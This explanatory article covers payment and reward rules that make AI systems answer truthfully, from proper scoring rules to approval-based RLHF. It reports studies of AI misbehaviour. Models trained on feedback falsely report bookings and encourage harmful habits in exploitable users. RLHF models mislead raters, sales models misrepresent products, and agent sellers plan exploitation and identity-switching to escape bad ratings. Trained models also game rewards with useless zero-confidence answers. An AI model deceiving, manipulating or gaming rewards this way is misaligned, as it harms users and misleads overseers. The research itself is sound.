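# Incentives for truthful answers from AI systems that sell or provide information

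## What it means for truthfulness to pay

An incentive for truthful answers is a payment rule under which a source of information does best by reporting what it believes. Economists call the study of such rules information elicitation, and their usual subjects are forecasters, survey respondents and product reviewers. The same problem arises with AI systems. When companies pay for advice from language models, or developers train those models by rewarding some answers over others, the answer that earns the highest reward may not be the true one.

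Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), following the economist Kenneth Arrow, explain in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets* why information is awkward to buy. A buyer often cannot tell how good an idea is before using it, and sometimes not for a long time afterwards, so sellers can pretend to have more information than they do. But if she sees the information before buying it, she has little reason left to pay.

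### One seller, one buyer

Suppose a retailer is considering moving its order system to a new supplier's platform. A successful move would gain it $4 million, a failed one would cost it $6 million, and staying put would change nothing. The managers put the chance of success at 50%, so moving would lose the retailer $1 million on average. An AI system could improve that estimate by reading the supplier's technical documents and failure logs, which nobody at the retailer can read with any confidence. The system is equally likely to find good news, which would raise the chance of success to 80%, or bad news, which would lower it to 20%.

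The AI system is the seller and the retailer is the buyer. The seller's private information is what it learns from the logs, its report is what it then tells the retailer, and its payment is whatever it earns for that report. With a commercial service, the money goes to the firm that runs the system, but the argument still holds as long as the firm builds the system to earn money. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) works through a similar case, in which providers on a marketplace advise a client on migrating a production system. The client pays for reports that inform its decision but makes the decision itself.

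Bergemann and Ottaviani measure the value of information as the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. Without a report, the retailer stays put and gains nothing. With a truthful report, it moves after good news, for an average gain of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = $2 million, and stays put after bad news. Good news comes half the time, so the report is worth $1 million before anyone opens the logs. The report has this value only if it follows the evidence. If the seller answers "80%" whatever the logs contain, a retailer that believes the answer will always move and will lose $1 million on average, which is worse than having no report.

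### A training reward plays the part of a payment

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats the retailer's problem and the problem of training a language model as the same problem, with the model as the seller and the evaluator as the buyer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard example, people's ratings of the model's answers play the role of prices, and training makes the model give highly rated kinds of answers more often.

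Researchers have taken the parallel between rewards and payments literally. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the words reward, score and payment interchangeably. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) takes the payments from an existing economic mechanism, computes what each of several answers to a question would have earned, and trains a model on the contrast between the answer that would have earned the most and the one that would have earned the least. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, an online proposal, would train a model by having it sell information to human raters who have problems to solve, with the model's profit as its reward.

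None of this requires the model to want money. Training makes highly rewarded answers more frequent, whatever goes on inside the model. But the theorems usually assume more. Mytsyk and colleagues model each answer as the move of a strategic agent that holds private information, has beliefs about the other answers and maximises its own score. They cite evidence in support that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can carry out Bayesian inference when developers train them for it. This evidence bears on whether a model can form the right beliefs, but not on whether it acts on them to raise its score. The argument has to rely on training to produce that behaviour.

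### Three ways for a report to fail

The seller may report something it doesn't believe, such as 80% when the logs support an estimate of 20%. It may leave out something important, truthfully telling the retailer that nine of the supplier's last ten migrations finished on time but not that a client lost its customer records in the tenth. Or it may not do the work needed to know, reporting 50% without reading the logs. It believes that figure, but the retailer learns nothing from it.

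Three terms help distinguish these failures. A report is *truthful* if it states what the seller believes, *accurate* if the belief is right, and *informative* if it leaves out nothing relevant. The lazy seller in the last case is truthful. So is a careful seller that reads everything and reports an 80% chance of success, even if the migration then fails. That one failure doesn't show that the report was inaccurate, because the accuracy of probabilities can be judged only over many cases. If they are accurate, about 80% of the migrations rated at 80% will succeed.

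The meaning of "truthful" varies between fields. Economists such as Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, use truth-telling to mean reporting one's private information as it is. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system "truthful" if its statements match the world and "honest" if it asserts only what it believes. A system that is "honest" in this sense is what the economists would call "truthful".

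Evans and colleagues had reasons to prefer the standard that compares statements with the world rather than with the model's beliefs. It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, and its beliefs are hard to verify. Worse, if training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, the model can satisfy both by coming to believe the statement. Nobody has to inspect the model's beliefs if a payment rule makes reporting them the best-paid option, but the model could still come to believe a rewarded falsehood. Evans and colleagues also point out that a system that believes nothing and says nothing trivially meets all their standards, so developers have to aim for useful answers as well as truthful ones.

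Whether a seller can hide a fact without lying depends largely on what the buyer asks. If the retailer asks for relevant facts, the seller can leave out the tenth migration without saying anything false. If the retailer asks for the seller's overall probability of success, that number should already account for the tenth migration, so a seller that wants to hide it must state a number it does not believe. Free-form advice lacks this protection. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh construct a case in which the buyer pays according to how much the information appears to have helped, and the seller earns more by disclosing one persuasive fact than by adding the context that weakens it.

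### Incentive compatibility

Let b be what the seller believes and r any report it could make. Let P(r, X) be the payment, where X stands for everything else that the payment depends on, such as the outcome, the buyer's verdict or the reports of other sellers. The payment rule is incentive-compatible if, for every belief b and every report r,

E[ P(b, X) | b ] ≥ E[ P(r, X) | b ]

Each side is the average payment that a seller with belief b expects. The seller therefore expects to earn at least as much from the true report as from any other. A commission on every migration violates this condition, because a seller that believes 20% earns more by reporting 80%.

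The sign in the formula allows ties, and under the simplest payment rule, a flat fee, every report earns the same. If the retailer pays $10,000 for any answer, a seller earns as much by reporting 20% as by reporting 80%. The truth earns at least as much as a lie, so the flat fee is incentive-compatible, but only weakly. A rule is *strictly* incentive-compatible when the true report earns more than every other. Under a flat fee, a supplier's offer of $500 for a recommendation is enough to make lying more profitable than telling the truth. In training, a reward that is the same for every answer has no effect on average, because the adjustments depend on differences in reward, so the model keeps whatever habits it had.

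The flat fee also gives the seller no reason to make an effort. If reading the logs costs $2,000 in computing time, a seller who reads them keeps $8,000 of the fee, while one who skips them keeps the full $10,000. Kong and Schoenebeck describe the same problem in surveys, where a reward for answering attracts people who answer many questions without trying to get them right. The formula doesn't account for effort because it takes the belief b as given. To get the work done, the buyer needs a second margin. The seller's expected payment after doing the work, minus the cost of the work, must exceed the most the seller could expect without doing it.

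When a seller's payment depends on other sellers' answers, the condition for truthfulness to pay is harder to state, because each seller's best answer depends on what the others do. Suppose the retailer asks two AI systems to answer "move" or "stay", each using its own sample of the logs, and pays each $10,000 if their answers match. If one seller finds good news, there is a 70% chance that the other has too, and the same holds for bad news. If the other seller is truthful, the truth earns $7,000 on average and the opposite answer earns $3,000. Truthful reporting by both is therefore an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which neither seller gains by departing alone. It is a strict equilibrium because a seller that departed alone would earn less on average.

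Truth-telling is not a *dominant* strategy, one that does best whatever the others do. If the second seller always says "move", a first seller with bad news earns nothing by telling the truth and $10,000 by going along. It is also an equilibrium for both sellers to always say "move", and this pays each of them $10,000 instead of $7,000. So a rule can make truth-telling an equilibrium and still have a better-paid equilibrium in which nobody reports anything useful. Kong and Schoenebeck call a rule focal if the truthful equilibrium brings the sellers the highest total payment of any equilibrium, so the matching rule is not focal.

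How much this equilibrium property matters in training is less clear. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four rewards computed from a model's own sampled answers, to see which made the model less inclined to give in to a user's mistaken view. Two of the four worked. Truth-telling is a highest-reward equilibrium under one of those two, but also under one of the two that did not work. The researchers tested on one dataset and offer their explanation as a conjecture.

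### Outer alignment

A training reward is outer-aligned if the behaviour it scores highest is the behaviour the designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model's own objective, if it has one, matches the objective used in training.

The difference between weak and strict incentives also matters for outer alignment. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a later post, defines an objective as outer-aligned only if *all* models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, have acceptable aims. A flat fee does not meet this definition, because a model that recommends every migration earns the same maximum as a truthful one. Under a strict rule, the model that recommends every migration earns less. Whether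 the truthful model also reads the logs and mentions the lost records depends on what else the reward measures.

### What a designer has to ask

No single payment rule suits every question, and the choice depends on what the buyer can check. The questions below run roughly from the easiest situation to the hardest. The answers can overlap, and Della Penna notes that a working system may combine several of the rules.

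1. Can anyone check the answer later? If the retailer moves, it will know within a year or so whether the new platform works. It can then use a proper scoring rule, a payment for a stated probability that depends on the outcome and is highest on average when the seller states its real belief.

2. Does the answer change the decision or the event? If the seller reports 20% and the retailer stays put, nobody ever learns whether the move would have worked. A gloomy forecast can also cause the failure it predicts, if managers respond by starving the project of staff. Here the designer needs a scoring rule adapted to decisions, for instance one that leaves some chance to every option or sets sellers against each other in a zero-sum contest. If the seller has an outside interest, a gain from the decision itself such as the supplier's $500, the payment for truth must outweigh it or compensate for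 it.

3. Can the buyer judge the answer after seeing it? The managers could not have read the logs themselves, but they may be able to follow an explanation of them. In that case they can pay for the ex-post value of the information, their own estimate, after inspection, of how much it improved the decision.

4. Are there other sellers? A second AI system that has read the same logs can bring up the lost customer records. If the retailer can judge the exchange as a whole, the marginal-value mechanism applies: each successive seller earns the improvement its message made, as the buyer estimates it once all the messages are in. If the retailer cannot judge even then, what remains is peer prediction, which pays a seller by how well its answer helps to predict the answers of others.

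5. Can the seller influence the grader? Whoever or whatever sets the payment may have read the seller's report first, and a persuasive report can shift the verdict on itself. The degree to which it can do so is leakage, and it can undermine any of the rules above. The remedy Della Penna proposes is to let every report inform the decision but to grade each seller against evidence produced without its own report, such as hidden tests, later audits or judgements drawn from the other sellers' reports.

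## What sellers learn when they are paid by sales or approval

Most buyers use none of the rules above and instead reward answers they like. A salesman on commission is paid when the customer buys, and a language model in training is rewarded when a rater prefers its answer. Nobody has to check whether the answer was true, which keeps costs low and probably explains why this rule is popular.

### The best-paid answer

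Let a(m) be the probability that the buyer approves message m, and suppose the seller earns a fee f for approval and nothing otherwise. The expected payment for m is f × a(m), so the seller earns the most on average by sending the message most likely to be approved. The seller's belief does not appear in this expression, so it can affect the payment only if buyers approve true messages more often than false ones.

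Suppose the retailer's managers now want to move to the new platform and will pay $10,000 only for a report they accept. The seller has found evidence in the logs against moving. A true recommendation to stay has a 30% chance of acceptance, and a false recommendation to move has an 80% chance, so the seller earns $3,000 on average by telling the truth and $8,000 by lying. When the logs support moving, the true recommendation is also the one the managers want. The seller therefore recommends moving whatever the logs contain, which leaves a retailer that trusts the report worse off than it would be without one.

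Training can turn such a difference in approval into a habit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then

odds after training = odds before training × exp(difference in reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take the two approval rates as rewards, so that the difference is 0.5, and take a model that at first gives the welcome falsehood 10% of the time. With β = 0.2, the trained model gives it about 58% of the time. With β = 0.1, the figure is 94%.

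### When approval favours the truth

Approval is a better guide when the buyer can spot errors. If the managers catch a false report with probability d and refuse to pay for it, the seller is paid for a false report with probability 0.8 × (1 − d). A truthful report then pays better if d exceeds 62.5%. The managers don't need to spot errors themselves if the errors become apparent before they pay. For example, approval given a year after the move would depend heavily on whether the platform worked.

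If payment comes first, the seller's reputation has to give it a reason to tell the truth. The lie gains the seller $5,000. Suppose the managers later discover it with probability q, and discovery costs the seller future business worth V. Telling the truth is more profitable when q × V is greater than $5,000. The future business must therefore be worth more than $10,000 if the managers discover half of all lies, and more than $100,000 if they discover one in twenty.

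As the seller comes to know more than the buyer, detection weakens first, because the buyer has less to check the report against. Errors that show up in the results are still easier to notice, since anyone can see that a migration has failed. But a single failure doesn't prove that the seller lied, and some bad advice is never discovered. Reputation depends on discovery, so it weakens too. A seller that knows its buyers well can also lie only to the people least likely to notice.

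The reward used in training usually has no term for reputation. The model is rewarded at the end of a conversation, and the firm that runs it bears any later loss of business.

### Models trained to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o compared the finished pitches with the product descriptions and flagged any misrepresentation.

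After either kind of training, Llama's pitches beat the original model's in about 56% of contests. Real people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, a similar share. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% under the first method and to 2.60% under the second, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, but the product description did not mention silicone.

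The larger of these increases is the 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract, which amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, but its sales hardly improved. El and Zou ran parallel tests with simulated voters and social media users. Disinformation in election messages rose from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama and from 5.70% to as much as 7.23% for Qwen. In social media posts, it almost tripled for Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but fell for Llama, from 7.78% to 5.53%.

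Most of these changes are in the direction we would expect from the payment rule, but they are small. One likely reason is that the models seldom lied to begin with. This kind of training can reinforce only what a model already produces, and a single pass through about a thousand products yielded few lies to reinforce.

### Sycophancy and the limits of raters

The best-documented effect of rewarding models for approval is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to put agreeing with its user ahead of the truth. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

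*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also reviews more recent comparisons, which had mixed results. In one, 11 models responding to moral conflicts took whichever side the user had taken in 48% of cases. In another, of 17 models, alignment tuning, the stage that includes RLHF, increased sycophancy, while larger models and those trained for reasoning resisted it better. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more sycophantic.

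*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of better preference data will solve sycophancy, because a rater who picks the better of two answers cannot express the difference between a good answer and an agreeable one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training instead. The trained model must not agree with users' stances more than it did before training, and within that limit it stays as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

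Models can win approval for wrong answers in ways other than agreeing with the rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups but hardly changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the question-answering set-ups and from 30% to 48% in programming.

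These figures need a large correction. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, was not given the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer diverged from correctness.

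Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The divergence also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the original effect was fragile, and the missing text may not fully explain it. Still, the re-run is good evidence against the claim that training on approval always makes answers less truthful. When the seller could find the right answer and the grader could check it, training on approval produced more correct answers.

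### Errors that surface after payment

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of approval matters by training two versions of a shopping chatbot on simulated feedback. One was rewarded based on ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other was rewarded based on ratings given after a language model had simulated what would happen after the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the chatbots for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see which products had the feature, but the shoppers could not.

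| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew what they had bought (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so an employer who paid by those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served shoppers better. The benefit score was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing, so the first chatbot's customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. But the remedy would not have penalized a chatbot for wrongly talking people out of a good product, because shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing further.

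A seller can also learn which buyers to deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to report a successful booking. In another, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice.

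The researchers wrote these users to be exploitable, so the experiment cannot measure how many real users are. It does show that a small share of bad feedback is enough to cause damage. The damage was also hard to detect, since scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

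### Advertising inside assistants

With a sales commission, the seller's payment and its outside interest are the same thing. Advertising brings that arrangement into AI assistants. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed the companies' official documents as of May 2026 and found mostly cautious designs, with clearly labelled sponsored units. Advertisers paid in familiar ways, such as by the view or click.

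Labelling advertisements protects users only if the rest of the answer is free of advertising. An earlier experiment, which *Just Ask for a Table* partly replicates, gave 23 models a gentle instruction from their operator to favour sponsored products. Most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The most effective of the short user prompts that *Just Ask for a Table* tested cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The title suggests that such a prompt might work because the higher price is hard to miss in a table.

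That defence works only if the user suspects something, and a single recommendation gives little cause for suspicion. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that the same request can bring up different products at different times, so an odd choice may look like chance. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how an assistant can steer users through its choice of questions, without saying anything false. If the sponsor's laptop has the best battery, the assistant asks about battery life and never about weight. The user answers truthfully, and an unbiased recommender that sees only those answers can still pick the wrong laptop. The evidence comes from a synthetic test, which does not measure how often real assistants do this.

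### Do markets discipline bad sellers?

Sellers that mislead their customers risk losing them, and a firm that sells AI advice has years of revenue at stake, but this deters deception only when customers are likely to notice it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. That flattery was hard to miss. The model that deceived 2% of its users would have drawn few complaints, since those users gave it a thumbs-up.

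*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation in a simulated market in which GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. A seller earned $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. Buyers discovered the true quality after the purchase and rated the seller publicly. Over five runs, only about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were deceptive, even though deception earned more per sale. The researchers ran no market without ratings, so the effect of ratings on honesty is unclear.

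In their stated plans, however, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% showed an intention to escape a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. Lei and colleagues cite a similar finding about human sellers, that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site.

This market was a favourable case for reputation because every buyer learned the truth after paying. Customers who buy expert advice may never learn whether they needed it. Economists call such services credence goods. In simulations in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), AI experts with no particular instructions always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. AI customers responded by staying away, which penalises dishonest experts but would also leave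 honest ones without customers. Making experts liable for solving the problem brought all the customers back. In a similar simulation in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), however, liable experts still overcharged unless their instructions told them to care about inequality.

A platform can try to build a reputation system out of complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in competition with rivals. Despite an instruction to be honest, the models fabricated product attributes at rates of 63–80%. A penalty proportional to complaints deters some of this, but it also hurts honest sellers, who receive a few mistaken complaints. And it is too lenient on trusted sellers, whose claims attract less scrutiny. Yang and colleagues therefore propose the penalty

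c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5% in their simulation, forgives the mistaken complaints. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as heavy for the most trusted seller as for the least trusted. The platform has to assume a value for λ, because it never finds out which buyers a listing misled.

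Even a well-designed penalty works only on sellers that respond to it. The models fabricated much less when the researchers reminded them to watch their reputation and sales each time their score fell. Just stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. The argument that markets will keep sellers honest assumes that sellers respond to penalties, but a model trained on single sales has no opportunity to learn to do so.

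Lei and colleagues had more success when they put the seller's money at risk. In a second version of their market, a seller could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim. A seller whose lie was proven lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a fraction p of such claims, lying earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 earned by honesty once p exceeds 25%. Deceptive sales fell to 14 of about 462 per run, or 3%, and both buyers and sellers ended up better off. When the researchers simulated a price war, deceptive sales were about as common as under ratings alone, though buyers and sellers still did better with the stakes than without them. Unlike ratings, stakes also require that someone be able to prove, after the sale, that the claim was false.

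## Paying for answers that can be checked later

When events will settle a question, the buyer can wait for the outcome and pay by a proper scoring rule, under which the seller earns the most on average by reporting what it really believes. The buyer then doesn't have to catch individual lies. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known of these rules in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

### Why the true belief pays best

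Let x be 1 if the retailer's migration succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let r be the probability of success that the seller reports. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, the seller pays the squared error (x − r)². Under the logarithmic rule, the seller receives ln r if the migration succeeds and ln(1 − r) if it fails. These logarithms are never positive, so a buyer using this rule has to add a fixed fee to make the job worth taking.

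Suppose the seller believes that the chance of success is b. With probability b the squared error will be (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − b it will be r². The expected loss is therefore

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The report r affects the expected loss only through the term (r − b)², so the loss is smallest when the seller reports its true belief, b. The remaining term, b(1 − b), comes from the seller's uncertainty, and no report can reduce it. The logarithmic rule is also proper. The slope of its expected payment with respect to r is b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below b and negative when r is above b, so the expected payment is highest at r = b.

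The table shows what a seller can expect if it believes the probability is 70%. The payment column assumes that the buyer pays $10,000 multiplied by one minus the squared error.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected payment | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | $7,500 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | $7,900 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | $7,500 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | $7,000 | minus infinity |

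The two rules differ most at the extremes. A seller that claims certainty and is wrong loses the whole stake under the quadratic rule, but its loss under the logarithmic rule has no limit, so designers usually restrict reports to a range such as 1% to 99%. Both rules give sellers only a weak incentive to avoid small misstatements. Reporting 75% instead of an honest 70% costs the seller only $25 on average under the quadratic rule.

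Formulas that look reasonable can still reward a false report. If the buyer charges for the plain error instead of its square, a seller that believes an event is 70% likely expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. The proof also assumes that the seller cares only about its average payment. A seller that dislikes risk will move its report towards 50%, because at 50% the quadratic rule pays the same whether or not the event happens.

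### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use a cruder rule, with one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is why hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, persist. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains factual errors.

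Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to grading and partly to how models are first trained. Models first learn to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Later training could teach it to do this, but developers compare their models on tests that count abstaining as failure.

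A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is more than the zero it gets for abstaining if p/(1 − p) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) Testers can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold written as a fraction. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the question, since a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty.

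*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports experiments by the same researchers. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% right answers and 76.8% wrong ones. GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks first, but subtracting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to make its best guess, its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%.

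They also gave the same questions to four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how answers would be scored. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

These experiments show that which model looks best depends on how answers are graded, and that telling models the scoring rule changes how they answer. They don't show that a model trained under better grading would hallucinate less. Testing that would require putting the scoring rule into the training reward.

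### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (z − q)²

The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely.

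The same reward follows from the penalties for wrong answers. Suppose the tester draws a threshold t at random after the model has stated its confidence q. If q is above t, the answer counts, and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. Otherwise the model scores zero, as if it had abstained. The model should then state its real confidence, because its answer will count exactly when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when rewards are averaged over thresholds in this way, the model never gains by misstating its confidence or answering badly on purpose. If the threshold is drawn with probability density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, the average reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

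The reward needs a term for being right. Under the Brier score alone, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and reports that confidence has an expected score of −0.21. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of zero, it gets a perfect score of zero. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, it learned to give useless answers and truthfully report no confidence in them, and the share of right answers fell almost to nothing.

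Weighting the Brier score too heavily causes a milder form of the problem. If the weight is doubled, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the model has less than an even chance of being right. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, the share of right answers fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems the model gave up altogether, but on an easier set it was hardly affected. Testing a reward on one dataset may therefore not reveal that it is flawed.

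Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They compared RLCR with the usual right-or-wrong reward. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later repeated the comparison on mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

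| Test | Right answers, usual reward | Right answers, RLCR | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, questions like those in training (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, six other kinds of question (Damani and colleagues) | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

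RLCR improved calibration every time, though much less outside the first test, and the Llama model lost seven points of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. In the first test, asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model can also have a low calibration error without its stated confidence helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that states 55% confidence in every answer and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A better test is how often the model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. In Lee and Lee's tests outside mathematics, RLCR reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.50 to 0.20, but Qwen then scored 0.54 on this test, where 0.50 is chance. The model seems mostly to have learned to be less confident about everything.

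Lee and Lee's own method has the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. After a right answer, the model loses reward for any gap between its two stated confidences. After a wrong one, it loses reward for any confidence it stated in its reasoning. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy and further reduced the calibration error, to 0.18 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama. But the new reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is 70% sure of its answer earns the most on average by stating a confidence of about 58% in it. Models trained in the usual way are overconfident, so an incentive to understate confidence can still improve their calibration.

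A designer can discourage overconfidence while keeping the reward proper. Tan and colleagues construct proper rewards that penalize overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount, and these generally produced less confident models. With the most asymmetric reward, however, correct answers fell from 53% to 33% on the easier questions in the difficult mathematics set.

All these rewards apply to a single answer and give the user no information about the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to distributions over several answers.

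### Paying for the work

A proper scoring rule makes the seller report what it believes, but the seller also needs a reason to investigate. A seller that hasn't read the logs believes 50%, and its expected squared error is 0.25. Reading them moves its belief to 80% or 20%, and either way the expected error falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With a stake of S dollars, reading the logs earns the seller an extra 0.09 × S dollars on average.

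If reading the logs costs $2,000, the stake must exceed $2,000/0.09, or about $22,200. With the $10,000 stake used above, the seller would have earned only $900 more by reading them, so it would have skipped them and truthfully reported 50%.

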